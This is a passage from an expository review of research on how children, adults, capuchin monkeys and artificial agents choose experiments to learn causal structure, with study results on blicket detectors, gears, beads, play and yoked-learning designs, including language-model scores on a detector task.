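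Their choice of tests also shows what they were aiming for. A person might choose the test that most increases her expected payment, the probability that her best guess is exactly right, or her information about all the graphs, including unlikely ones. Among simple models of these aims, information gain best described 117 of the 139 people. The fit improved when the researchers added two limits: the learner forgets part of the evidence before each new test, and she favours graphs that agree with the arrows she has already drawn. The second limit can be a sensible response to the first, since someone who has forgotten why she drew an arrow may assume that she had a reason. The model with both limits described 103 people best. It still needed forgetting to fit people who could see a record of all their tests, so the "forgetting" probably includes a habit of giving recent results too much weight.

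One clear weakness in people's choice of tests was that they rarely switched one circle on while holding another off. They did this in only 7% of tests, compared with about 30% for an ideal information seeker. In 74% of tests, they switched on one circle and left the others free. Controlled tests are needed to distinguish a chain, A → B → C, from the same chain with an extra arrow from A straight to C. In the first version of the experiment, 18 of 79 people added the extra arrow when it wasn't there, and 20 drew the chain correctly.

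### Tests that also teach the rule

A learner who expects to meet more machines of the same kind has a reason to find out how they work in general. In the four-object example, a pair is the best first test for identifying the active objects and the rule together. It is also the best first test for the rule alone, with an expected gain of 0.24 bits, against 0.16 for testing three objects. But a learner who cares only about which objects are active should start with three, which gives an expected 0.49 bits about them, against 0.43 for a pair.

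Jiang and Lucas built a model with a weight, *w*, that sets the balance between these aims:

value of a test = *w* × (expected gain about the rule) + (1 − *w*) × (expected gain about which blocks are blickets)

The model rescales each of the two gains to run from 0 to 1 before combining them. Its beliefs about the rule are overhypotheses, which it carries from one machine to the next, but it resets its beliefs about which blocks are blickets for each new machine. It considers 400 versions of the rule, which differ in how many blickets the machine needs and how reliably it responds.

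In their first experiment, 212 adults practised on one or two machines and then tried a new one with nine blocks. Some machines needed one blicket and others needed any two, the looser kind of conjunctive rule. People who had practised on two-blicket machines put more blocks on the new machine in their first test, before they had any evidence about it. This makes sense if the new machine follows the same rule, because a single block can never turn on a two-blicket machine. But practice on two-blicket machines did not make people detectably better at identifying the blickets on a new two-blicket machine with nine blocks. The researchers suspected that this task was too hard, and a six-block version in the next experiment did show an improvement.

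In that second experiment, 250 adults had one practice machine and then 20 tests on the six-block machine. Jiang and Lucas compared several models by the average probability each assigned to the test a person chose from the 64 possible combinations of blocks. Random choice gives 0.016. A model that updates its beliefs about the rule, but chooses tests only to identify the current blickets, scored 0.018. The full model scored 0.055. Among the people it described best, about 82% of the fitted weights favoured learning the rule over identifying the blickets.

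A version that seeks information about the rule but forgets it between machines did slightly better still on average, at 0.059. The full model best described more individuals than any other model, and the two together best described 74% of participants. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that people test for the rule than that they carry it over to new machines. It also gives weaker evidence for Jiang and Lucas's conclusion that people sacrifice present learning for the future, because knowing the rule helps to identify the blickets on the current machine, and part of each participant's bonus depended on choosing good examples to teach someone else how that machine worked.

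### When the calculation is too large

Expected information gain quickly becomes impractical to calculate in full as the number of variables grows. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. If the learner can set each variable on or off or leave it free, she must consider every possible result of every intervention. Choosing one test then requires calculating 1,600 probabilities for three variables and about 30 million for five. Nobody does this in their head, so a good fit between people's choices and information gain can't show that they calculate it.

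Bramley and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation, which they name after the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank. The learner keeps only one graph in mind. After each test she reconsiders a few arrows, one at a time, treating the rest of the graph as correct and using only the evidence since she last changed her mind. The method borrows from a statistical sampling technique in which many small random revisions eventually produce each graph about in proportion to its probability. A person who makes only a few revisions gets a rougher answer that depends on which graph she started with.

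Choosing a test becomes easier in the same way. She picks one uncertain part, such as a single arrow or the effects of a single variable, and looks for the test from which she would learn the most about it. This could explain the mistakes with chains, because someone who asks whether A affects C before she has found the route through B has no reason to hold B off.

In an experiment with 120 adults, people changed an average of 1.7 connections between successive guesses on four-variable problems. They would have changed an average of 2.9 if they had drawn each guess afresh in proportion to its probability given all the evidence. In another experiment, 111 students explained six of their tests in writing. They most often began by asking what one component could affect, then moved on to particular connections. The plank-by-plank model, in which people revise their current guess piece by piece,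 gave the best overall fit to people's guesses. However, strategies varied, and a much simpler rule of thumb was a strong competitor. Someone following this rule switches components on and draws an arrow to whatever responds, which works well except when effects are indirect.

Even a learner who can do the whole calculation may go wrong by looking only one test ahead. Suppose a reading light has stopped working because of one faulty part. There is a one-half chance that it is the bulb, and a one-sixth chance each that it is the fuse, the switch or the cable. Replacing the bulb alone has the highest expected gain, 1 bit. Replacing the bulb and fuse together offers 0.92. But if the owner has time for only two tests, she should start with the bulb and fuse, put the old parts back, and then replace the bulb and switch. If the light works both times, the bulb was faulty. If it works only the first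 time, it was the fuse, if only the second time, the switch, and if neither, the cable. Had she started with the bulb alone, she would have a one-in-three chance of ending with two suspects. (With no limit on tests, starting with the bulb is better, at 1.83 tests on average against 2.)

For small causal systems, planning two tests ahead instead of one seems to matter little. In the simulations in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, an information seeker that planned two tests ahead scored 14.6 out of 15, the same as one that planned a single test ahead. Models that planned two tests ahead best described only 6 of the 139 participants, and those 6 scored poorly.

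A more serious problem is that the calculation covers only the hypotheses the learner has thought of. Suppose she takes the "any" rule for granted on the four-object machine. Testing each object alone then looks ideal, with an expected gain of 1 bit per test. If the "all" rule holds instead and two objects are active, all four tests leave the machine off. She becomes certain that no object is active, so every further test has an expected gain of zero.

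Overhypotheses offer a partial remedy, because a learner with beliefs about kinds of rule can construct hypotheses about a machine she has never seen. In *Learning Causal Laws*, Tenenbaum and Niyogi (2003) argue that people's knowledge of a domain includes general laws of this sort, and they found in an experiment that people can learn such laws quickly in an unfamiliar domain. Even a little doubt about the rule can be enough. If the learner had given the "all" rule a 10% chance at the start, four failures in a row would raise that chance to 57%. Putting all four objects on together, the worst first test in the table, would then have an expected gain of almost 1 bit. But she still could not learn a rule that she had given no chance, such as one in which the order of the objects matters.

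## What children do when a toy is ambiguous

Unlike the adults in these experiments, who knew they were solving a causal puzzle and in some cases earned money for getting it right, a preschooler at play has no instructions. The psychologist Jean Piaget nevertheless believed that young children learn about causes by acting on things. But Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, point out that a child can do far more things to a toy than she has time to try, so if she plays unsystematically she will rarely produce the evidence she needs. They suggest that children play more with toys whose workings are unclear. Children would then spend their time where there is something to learn, even if they had no idea how to design an experiment. A bolder claim is that preschoolers also choose the actions that would resolve the ambiguity.

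### A box with two levers

Schulz and Bonawitz tested 64 children aged four and five, most of them visitors to a science museum. Each child sat with an experimenter at a red box with two levers, which made a toy duck and a straw puppet pop up. Both toys came up in the middle of the box, so their positions gave no clue about which lever moved which toy. In the confounded condition, the child and the experimenter counted to three and each pressed one lever at the same time, and they did this three times. In three comparison conditions, they also pressed the levers together at least once, but the child saw what each lever did by itself too.

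The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box with a single lever and left the child alone with both boxes for a minute. Children usually prefer a new toy. Those who had seen the levers work separately played longer with the yellow box in two of the comparison conditions, and about equally with both boxes in the third. Those who had only seen the levers pressed together played longer with the old red box. They were also equally likely to reach for either box first, whereas most children in each comparison condition reached for the yellow one first. The ambiguity therefore seems to have affected their first choice as well as how long they played, though the evidence for the first choice is weaker.

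In the confounded condition, 12 of the 16 children (75%) pressed each lever separately, which they had to do to find out what each one does, compared with 31% to 50% of the children in the comparison conditions. But the children in the confounded condition also spent more time with the red box, so they would have been more likely to press each lever alone even if they were pressing at random. Schulz and Bonawitz didn't ask the children afterward how the box worked.

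### Pulling the beads apart

In *Where science starts*, Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) designed an experiment to tell deliberate tests from lucky ones. They showed 60 preschoolers, with an average age of four and a half, a machine that lit up and played music. The experimenter put four beads on it one at a time. All four set it off for 20 of the children, but only two did for the other 40. She then brought out two new pairs of beads, one that the children could pull apart and one that was glued together. Each pair set off the machine, and the child then had a minute to play.

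The first four beads affect how much there is to learn about the new ones. Suppose any working bead is enough to set off the machine. If half of all beads work, testing one bead from a successful pair yields an expected 0.92 bits of information. If nine in ten work, the test yields only 0.44 bits, because both beads in the pair probably work. Putting the whole pair back on the machine reveals nothing new in either case.

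Only 1 of the 20 children who had seen every bead work separated the new pair and tested both beads. Of the 40 who had seen only some beads work, 19 did. The researchers sorted the children's play into seven kinds of activity, and the average child in every group tried about four, so more varied play doesn't explain the difference. The groups differed reliably only in how many children put the separated beads on the machine.

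In a second experiment, 40 other children received only a glued pair. Nobody had shown them how to test one half of it. Among the children who had seen a mixture of working and useless beads, 9 of 20 stood the pair on end, so that a single bead touched the machine, and then tried the other end. Only 1 of the 20 who had seen every bead work did the same. Cook and colleagues hadn't thought of this test themselves until some children tried it in a pilot study. (The children were wrong about the machine, which an experimenter controlled with a hidden switch. But it was the right test for anyone who believed that a bead had to touch the machine to work.)

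This is much better evidence than the lever study that preschoolers choose actions for the information they give. But it comes from fewer than half of the children with ambiguous beads, because the rest never completed the test. All the children had also watched the experimenter try the first four beads one at a time. They might have noticed that they knew which beads worked when the beads were apart, and only then realized that separating them would help. Cook and colleagues can't rule this out, though they find it less plausible for the glued pair, because children could not recreate the earlier situation with it.

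### Learning from the gears

To learn much from a good test, a child has to be able to interpret the result. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, studied this ability with a box that had a switch and two interlocking gears. With both gears in place and the switch on, the gears turn together. This could happen in four ways, and a child can tell them apart by removing each gear in turn and switching the box on.

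| How the toy works | Gear A alone, switch on | Gear B alone, switch on |
|---|---|---|
| A turns B | Turns | Stays still |
| B turns A | Stays still | Turns |
| The switch turns each gear separately | Turns | Turns |
| Each gear needs the other | Stays still | Stays still |

In the first experiment, the experimenter removed the gears and the child chose from three pictures of how the toy might work. The 70 children were aged three and a half to five and a half. In the three main conditions, between 55% and 60% chose correctly on both trials, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Another group saw the same removals but couldn't see the switch, so a gear might have been still only because the power was off. These children chose at random, as expected if they were relying on the logic of the test and not just on which gear moved.

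Children did less well when they had to produce the evidence themselves. Schulz and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that children's spontaneous play with the gears can produce the evidence needed to work out the structure. McCormack, Bramley and colleagues (2016), in *Children's use of interventions to learn causal structure*, interpret that experiment less favourably, noting that some of the four- and five-year-olds did not remove the right gears, and that even the children who removed the right ones failed to recognise when one gear was driving the other.

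The task is easier when children choose between two tests. Lapidow and Walker, in *Does the intuitive scientist conduct informative experiments?*, let four- to six-year-olds choose which of two gears to remove. In one such experiment, two gears turn together, either because both work or because gear A works and pushes a broken gear B. Watching A alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because A turns either way. Most children chose to see B alone, and those who did were more likely to reach the right conclusion. The children did well, given that adults often activate the part with the most effects even when they can predict what will happen.

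### Better tests between five and eight

McCormack and colleagues gave 77 children aged five to eight a harder problem, a box with three shapes that could rotate. Shape A might turn B and C directly, or A might turn B, which then turned C, or A might turn C, which then turned B. The children could spin any shape, or hold one still and spin another. They knew they had to find out how the box worked in a limited number of tries.

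Spinning A is uninformative because all three shapes move whichever structure is correct. If the three structures are equally likely, spinning B has an expected information gain of 0.92 bits, since C will move only if B drives it. If C doesn't move, spinning C identifies the correct structure. From the age of six or seven, children could use the results of their own tests to identify a chain. Older children needed fewer tries to produce the necessary evidence, and their tests were more informative by the standard of an ideal Bayesian learner. Children who ran more informative tests were more likely to choose the correct structure.

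Six-year-olds struggle with the rotating box, although four-year-olds can test beads. Each bead test shows on its own whether that bead works, but with the box the child has to remember several results and combine them into one structure. McCormack and colleagues had suspected this difficulty in an earlier study, in which an experimenter ran the tests. Even seven- and eight-year-olds could not reliably use the more complex tests to recognise that A was turning both of the other shapes directly. A child who learns only one pair at a time can make the same mistake as some of the adults, who added an extra arrow to a chain.

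### Changing one thing at a time

A child might be able to run a good test without being able to say why her earlier evidence was inadequate. Moeller, Sodian and Sobel (2022), in *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, looked for both abilities in the same 57 children, aged three to six. The machine in the study lit up if at least one brick on it was a "toma". In one task, a stick of four glued bricks lit the machine, and the experimenter asked whether the child could know for sure which bricks were tomas. On 39% of trials, children recognised that they couldn't know, and on 22% they could also explain why. Older children did better on both measures.

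In another task, a stick made of bricks X and Y lit the machine, and the child had to find out whether X was a toma. She could try a stick that kept Y and replaced X with a new brick, or a stick with two new bricks. Keeping Y is the better choice because it makes a controlled test. If the machine then stays dark, Y can't be a toma, so X must have lit it the first time. The children chose this stick on 66% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the sticks had three bricks and there were three to choose from, they chose the controlled test on 43% of trials, which was not clearly better than the 33% expected by chance.

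Children who were good at noticing confounded evidence were no better at choosing the controlled test. Choosing well also didn't mean that a child understood the result. The chosen stick always failed to light the machine, and children who had picked an uninformative stick were just as likely to conclude that X was a toma as those who had picked an informative one. Only children who chose well and gave a relevant reason did better at interpreting the outcome. Some of the youngest may have succeeded by picking the stick that looked most like the original, since younger children did better than older ones on the two-brick task. The low scores are convincing, but the claim that the two abilities develop independently is less well supported. With 57 children and only two trials of each task, a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

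Earlier research on science education, summarised by Moeller and colleagues, was less encouraging than the bead study. It found that children in their first years of school can learn to vary one factor while keeping the others constant if someone teaches them, but they don't do it spontaneously until about the fourth grade, when they are nine or ten. Some still have trouble in middle school. These findings leave open why four-year-olds in the bead study could isolate a bead.

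The tasks explain much of this. Suppose a class wants to know what makes a toy car roll quickly down a ramp, and a boy races a heavy car with large wheels against a light car with small ones. He can't test weight by itself, as he could test a single bead, because a car without wheels won't roll. To test weight, he has to compare two cars with the same wheels and different weights. He probably also has beliefs about how weight affects speed, but none about which plastic bead plays music. Cook and colleagues argue that such prior beliefs and the larger number of variables in school tasks can hide reasoning abilities that children show in simpler settings.

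The standard of success is different too. A preschooler in the bead study succeeded if she tested both beads at any point during a minute of otherwise aimless play. A science teacher expects a pupil to plan a comparison and explain why it is fair. The bead results therefore make it plausible that four-year-olds can find an isolating test when the toy offers an obvious one, but they give no reason to expect a general method that would carry over to cars and ramps. (Changing one thing at a time isn't always the best policy anyway. On the four-object detector, the best first test was a pair.)

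### Capuchins at the blicket detector

The children with the levers and beads got no prize for working out how the toys worked. Edwards, Rottman and colleagues (2014), in *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, tried to find out whether monkeys would also investigate a blicket detector without a prize for working it out. Placing the right object on the detector made a toy dog light up and squeak and sent a grape down a ramp.

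The monkeys did well in experiments with grapes. In one, they saw an object fail to activate the machine alone and then succeed alongside a known blicket. They saw another object fail once and succeed once, both times alone. Each object had been on the machine for one success and one failure, but on 96% of trials four monkeys preferred the object that had worked by itself, a distinction children also make.

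The researchers then detached the grape dispenser and gave each monkey 30 seconds to try two new objects and see which one made the dog squeak. They then reattached the dispenser and let the monkey place one object. Trying the objects first would have been an easy way to earn a grape, but two of the four monkeys never did it, and the other two did it on only 2 of their 15 trials each. In a further session, an experimenter prompted them to try the objects, and they did so on 15 of 20 trials. They then picked the right object on 8 of those 15 trials, no better than guessing.

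Edwards and colleagues conclude that capuchins learn about causes to get a direct reward and, unlike people, don't learn for learning's sake. The study tested only four laboratory monkeys, and their training further weakens the evidence. Before the test, each monkey had to learn to stop putting familiar objects on the machine while the dispenser was off. The researchers reasoned that the monkeys had nothing left to learn from these objects, but a monkey could instead have learned to ignore the machine when there are no grapes. The prompted trials raise another doubt, because if the monkeys couldn't use the squeak to predict the grape, trying the objects had no value for them, however curious they were.

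Language also helps children. In the bead study, the experimenter said she wondered what made the machine go. *Inferring Unseen Causes* (Civelek, Call and Seed, 2020) reports that neither three-year-olds nor chimpanzees did better than chance at using a sound to work out where a reward was hidden, but the three-year-olds improved when the experimenter used causal language. A fair comparison between species would have to account for this help.

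### Play that makes things harder

Laura Schulz worked on the lever, bead and gear studies, but she has since questioned how much of play those studies explain. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) accept that exploration responds to uncertainty, even in infancy. Eleven-month-olds tend to bang an object that seems to have passed through a solid wall and to drop one that seems to have defied gravity. They stop investigating this way if they learn that the wall had a hole in it. But children also make easy things difficult for no obvious benefit, such as by going down slides backwards or crossing the dining room without touching the floor.

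Chu and Schulz tested this with 38 four- and five-year-olds in two rooms. In one room, a box of stickers sat at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. In the other, some pencils were in a cup on a low desk and others were stuck to the wall, some too high to reach without jumping. Each child did one task as a favour ("Could you help me?") and the other as play ("Maybe you could play a game"). The researchers counted a child as choosing the option that took more effort if she took a detour or hopped to the stickers, or took a pencil from the wall.

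In a second set of tasks, children had to search for something. In one version, a ball was either in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. If the two sides are equally likely, opening the single drawer first has an expected information gain of 1 bit, against 0.25 bits for opening one of the twelve. A child who opens the single drawer first needs 4.25 openings on average to find the ball, compared with 9.75 for a child who opens the twelve first. In another version, the child had to find the button that played music, which was on either a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. In the practical condition, the child needed the ball for a ramp or the music for a dancing puppet. In the play condition, the search was a game of hide-and-seek.

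| Task (ages four and five) | Chose the costly option for a practical purpose | Chose the costly option in play |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Fetching a pencil | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Searching, first experiment | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, repeat experiment | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The difference for pencils alone could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear, and confusion about which option is easier doesn't explain it. Before the hide-and-seek search, the experimenter asked the children where they would look if they "really wanted" to find the target. About three-quarters named the smaller set, including most of those who had just chosen to play with the larger one. Three-year-olds, by contrast, mostly chose the larger set even for a practical purpose, and they couldn't reliably say which was easier.

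The children still behaved systematically after making things harder for themselves. Of the 12 who didn't go straight to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, including one who went round it five times. Everyone who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it. In play, 22 children, some of them three-year-olds, chose the eight-button toy and didn't find the music at once, and 18 of the 22 pressed the buttons in order. Chu and Schulz call this conditional rationality, meaning that a child invents a goal or an obstacle and then pursues the goal efficiently within the limits she has set.

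This is hard to explain if play maximises information. The stickers were in plain view, so children could learn nothing about their location by walking round the spiral. The search results are easier to reconcile with that view. The experimenter said that she would hide the ball and asked which drawers the child wanted to play with. A child could have taken this to mean that the ball would be in whichever set the child picked. There would then be no uncertainty about the ball's location with the single drawer and 3.6 bits of uncertainty with the twelve, so a child seeking information would choose the twelve. Chu and Schulz acknowledge another possible explanation, that the children were responding to the normal meanings of "play" and "game", but they doubt it.

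Chu and Schulz propose that the reward in play may come from thinking rather than from learning. Expected information gain can rank the tests that bear on a question, but a child first needs a question, which the experimenter supplied in the bead study. A child who invents a pointless problem has to make plans that she would never otherwise have considered, and some of them may turn out to be useful. They describe this as exploring different ways to explore. A child who only ran the most informative test she could think of would miss anything outside the possibilities she had already imagined, like the learner who is certain that the machine follows the "any" rule.

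Chu and Schulz call these ideas speculative, and their experiments didn't measure whether children who took the long way round came up with anything new. A simpler explanation is that the children may have wanted a challenge because the tasks were so easy, or may have enjoyed choosing the difficulty themselves. Chu and Schulz also note that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun.

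## Whether the learner must do the acting

The girl could find out about the red block without touching the box if she watched her brother take the blue block off. She would see the same intervention and result as he would, so it isn't obvious that doing it herself would teach her more.

Acting could help the learner in four ways. It can produce better data than waiting for something to happen. It lets her test the hypotheses she has in mind, which another person may not be testing. She knows which change came from outside the system, because she made it. Acting may also hold her attention.

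Psychologists separate these benefits with yoked designs. They pair each person who runs tests with a yoked learner who sees exactly the same evidence. If the first person still learns more, better data can't be the reason. Some yoked learners carry out the other person's tests on instruction, which shows whether choosing the tests matters. Others only watch, which shows whether handling the apparatus matters. Researchers can also hide which changes were interventions, to measure how much that knowledge helps. Engagement is the hardest benefit to isolate, because someone who decides what to try is probably also more attentive than someone following instructions.

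### Adults at the nexiom machine

Samiei and colleagues used a yoked design with their four-object detector. They called the active objects "nexioms" so that participants wouldn't connect the task with earlier blicket studies. They divided 306 adults equally into three groups. Active explorers chose what to test and when to stop. Each passive observer watched one explorer's tests and results. Each passive proposer suggested tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead. Half of each group had a machine with the conjunctive ("all") rule, and their scores were as follows.

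| Group (51 adults each, conjunctive rule) | Identified the objects exactly | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Passive observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Passive proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Scores were generally higher under the disjunctive ("any") rule, and active explorers again did best.

The observers had the same data as the explorers and could see which objects were on the machine for each test. The explorers' advantage in identifying the objects must therefore come from something else, such as testing their own hypotheses or paying closer attention. Explorers can also repeat a test they have forgotten, which observers can't do. With groups of this size, the gap of 0.13 in choosing the rule could be due to chance. Samiei and colleagues conclude that adults did badly on conjunctive rules in earlier studies largely because an experimenter had chosen the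 evidence.

The explorers did not always gather enough evidence. The 34 who fully solved the conjunctive machine averaged 11.2 tests, but the average for all 51 was 9.6. The 17 who failed must therefore have averaged about six, and their yoked observers had to work from the same short records.

The passive proposers' score of 0.12 is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues take it as evidence that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. But loss of control can't explain why the proposers did worse than the observers, who had no control either. The proposers also had to deal with results that didn't match their suggestions.

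Suppose objects 1 and 2 are active and the machine needs both. A proposer suggests testing them together, but the explorer paired with her tests object 3 alone, so she learns that the machine stayed off. If she takes this as the result of the test she proposed, she will rule out the correct answer. If she and the explorer each picked at random from the 15 possible combinations, she would get the wrong result for her proposal 39% of the time. Samiei and colleagues don't make clear whether proposers could also see which objects had produced each result. Even if they could, keeping track of two sets of tests might have confused them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mismatched feedback does harm than that learners need control. A group told to carry out an explorer's tests would have been a fairer comparison.

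Samiei and colleagues also gave the task to six language models, which chose their own tests. Each model had 24 trials per rule, four for each of the six possible pairs of active objects.

| Learner | Objects and rule both right, conjunctive | Objects and rule both right, disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adult active explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
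| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally scored below the "top human" participants on the conjunctive rule. But they defined top humans as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and developers have since released stronger models. The researchers also turned off the random variation in the models' answers, so the four trials with each pair may have been nearly identical.

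When a model misidentified the objects, it usually got just one wrong, which was less common among people. No model had to learn from another's tests, so the experiment can't support the researchers' further claim that language models don't consistently gain from choosing their own.

### When choosing makes little difference

McCormack and colleagues found no such advantage in children. In their second experiment, 140 children aged five to eight worked on the same problem of the three rotating shapes, but each received the tests that a child in the first experiment had chosen. Half carried out the tests themselves, following picture cards that the experimenter pointed to, while the other half watched the experimenter carry them out.

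When the structure was a chain, 56% of the children who chose their own tests identified it, compared with 49% of those who followed instructions and 46% of those who watched. When one shape drove both others, the figures were 76%, 80% and 66%, in the same order. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 70 children in each group, a real advantage of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

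Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement with the nexiom study. The children knew that one of three pictures was right, so they didn't have to think of the hypotheses themselves. They also had at least 12 tries, and in the first experiment they had produced enough evidence to solve the problem after an average of 2.75 tests, so almost any child's full set of tests was good enough for another child. The adults in the nexiom study had 32 hypotheses to consider, and nobody told them about the two possible rules until they had finished testing. McCormack and colleagues suggest another reason, that the effort of choosing and running tests may have cancelled out the benefit.

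Choosing may still have changed how the children learned. Among those who chose, children with more informative tests were more likely to identify the chain. Among the yoked children, who saw the same tests, the quality of the tests made no detectable difference. McCormack and colleagues suggest that a child who picks a test to check a particular idea is better placed to use the result. But an able child may both choose better tests and reason better about them. The yoked child would see the same tests without having the same ability, so the link between test quality and success could disappear in the yoked group even if choosing had no effect on learning.

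Findings from studies of adults also differ on what makes acting useful. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people who intervened on an unreliable causal chain identified it more often than people who only observed it. Two further experiments ruled out differences in information as the explanation, and a fourth supported timing instead. A person who has just acted can assume that whatever changes next is probably an effect of her action, and a bystander who sees her act could use the same cue.

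David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir (2006) instead found that adults learned better from actions they chose themselves than from carrying out someone else's instructions, as Sobel and Sommerville (2010) report in *The importance of discovery in children's causal learning from interventions*. The disadvantage of following instructions was smaller when learners could more easily understand the decisions behind the other person's tests. This suggests that people who carry out someone else's tests learn less partly because they don't know what each test is for.

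### Learning from other people's actions

A learner who doesn't act can still watch someone who does, and toddlers seem to learn much more from this than from watching events that happen on their own. Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, showed children a block that slid along a stage, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A toy plane wired to the base then lit up and spun. After several repeats, 16 of 18 toddlers (average age two) and 16 of 18 preschoolers (average age almost four) looked towards the plane in anticipation when the block reached the base.

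The experimenter then gave each child the block and asked her to make the toy go. Of the 16 preschoolers who had anticipated the plane, 10 pushed the block to the base without help. None of the 16 toddlers did so in a minute of free play. After a hint, 14 toddlers pushed it, but none of them looked to see whether the plane would start. The toddlers could predict the plane from the block, but showed no sign of expecting that they might start it by moving the block themselves. Lack of interest doesn't explain this, because they all worked the plane repeatedly after the experimenter showed them that the block could start it.

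In further experiments, toddlers succeeded when an agent able to act purposefully started the events, when the objects touched, or when the experimenter used causal language. Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise report that toddlers act on a predictive link when an agent starts the event or an adult describes it causally. In a study described in *The case of CAUSE*, young children drew causal conclusions more readily when a hand moved an object than when the object moved without one. *Chimpanzees use observed temporal directionality to learn novel causal relations* gives a reason, citing the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues: events that reliably follow an action are usually its effects.

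The toddlers' caution was somewhat reasonable. In Bonawitz and colleagues' first experiment, a hidden assistant moved the block and switched on the plane, so the two events did have a common cause. When a person moves a block in plain view for her own reasons, a hidden common cause is less likely, and a child watching can treat her action as an intervention. But a toddler who suspected a common cause could easily have tested the idea by pushing the block.

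### What teaching does to exploration

If children learn from other people's interventions, a teacher can save them a lot of trial and error, but they may stop looking for what the teacher didn't show them. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues reported this effect in 2011, and *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) tested how far it extends.

Exploring less after a lesson can be sensible. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to have one function or several, and that a teacher who knows the toy would show more than one function 80% of the time if it had several. When she shows only one, the chance that there are others falls from one in two to one in six. If searching would settle the question, the expected information gain from a search falls from 1 bit to 0.65. But if an adult shows one function and then has to leave suddenly, the child has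 no reason to think the demonstration was complete.

Zsoldos and Király gave preschoolers aged four to six a toy with four functions: a squeaker, a light, a ladybird that climbed a tube and a periscope with a turtle inside. Four groups had 32 children each, and another 20 children played without any lesson or interruption. In two of the four groups, an adult demonstrated one function, and in the other two, the child found one alone before the adult interrupted. The adult then either said "This is how this toy can be played with!" or made no such comment, and left the child to play.

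| Before free play | Different actions tried | Other functions found | Share of play spent on the known function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated, with the comment | 4.4 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Adult demonstrated, then broke off to do something else | 6.2 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Child discovered, with the comment | 5.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Child discovered, and the adult said only "Super" | 6.1 | 1.0 | 43% |

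Children who heard the comment tried an average of 1.7 fewer actions after a demonstration, but only 0.3 fewer after discovering a function themselves. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other. The evidence for this is mixed. Across all four groups, children who heard the comment tried fewer actions (5.1 against 6.1). The researchers had also replaced ten children in the discovery groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function, so those groups contained only children who were ready to explore, and such children may be less easily put off by a teacher.

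Sobel and Sommerville found that the order of play and demonstration also matters. They gave 61 four-year-olds a box of four coloured lights, some of which turned on others. One group played with the buttons and then watched an experimenter press each button once. A second group watched first and then played, and a third only watched. When the lights formed a chain, the first group answered 79% of the questions about it correctly, the second 66% and the third 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

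The children who played produced their own evidence, so this wasn't a yoked comparison. On the chain, those who played first pressed single buttons an average of 32 times, compared with 17 for those who had already seen the demonstration. The number of single presses didn't predict a child's score, so more data doesn't obviously explain the advantage. Sobel and Sommerville suggest that children may find their own discoveries more rewarding or remember them better. They can't rule out that the children who played first were more engaged, but they doubt it, because children who played after a demonstration did no better than those who never played.

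### Agents trained on recordings of experiments

A learner might also pick up the habit of experimenting by watching, before running any experiments itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an artificial agent entirely on recordings of an expert program, and only to predict the expert's actions. In each recording, a new causal graph linked five variables. The expert set each variable once to see what changed, then took the action that would raise a target variable the most.

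In the recordings, variable D never affected variable E. The researchers then let the agent experiment for itself on graphs in which the strongest influence on E ran through D. It discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of the target. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered, it learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen in the recordings.

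The agent still had to act when it met a new system. Agents that could only watch the new variables, both in training and in the test, did much worse. The recordings also had to be varied. The original set covered 1,277 graph structures. With 428, the agent handled new links less well, and with 195 it handled them poorly. In a harder task with images, agents learned much better if their training included explanations of each result. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply an experimental strategy from four worked examples to a new kind of case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

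These results are consistent with the limits on what watching can reveal, because the recordings contained interventions. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to reading a scientific paper, where the data are experimental even though the reader didn't collect them. They don't claim that passive training works as well as active training. Their causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, the agents had few actions to choose from, and the expert in the recordings already knew how to experiment. It is also hard to tell how far the finding extends to newer language models, because they often learn from feedback on their own outputs as well as from text. GPT-5's score on the nexiom machine task therefore can't show what a model learns about experimenting from reading alone.

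## Why children explore more than adults

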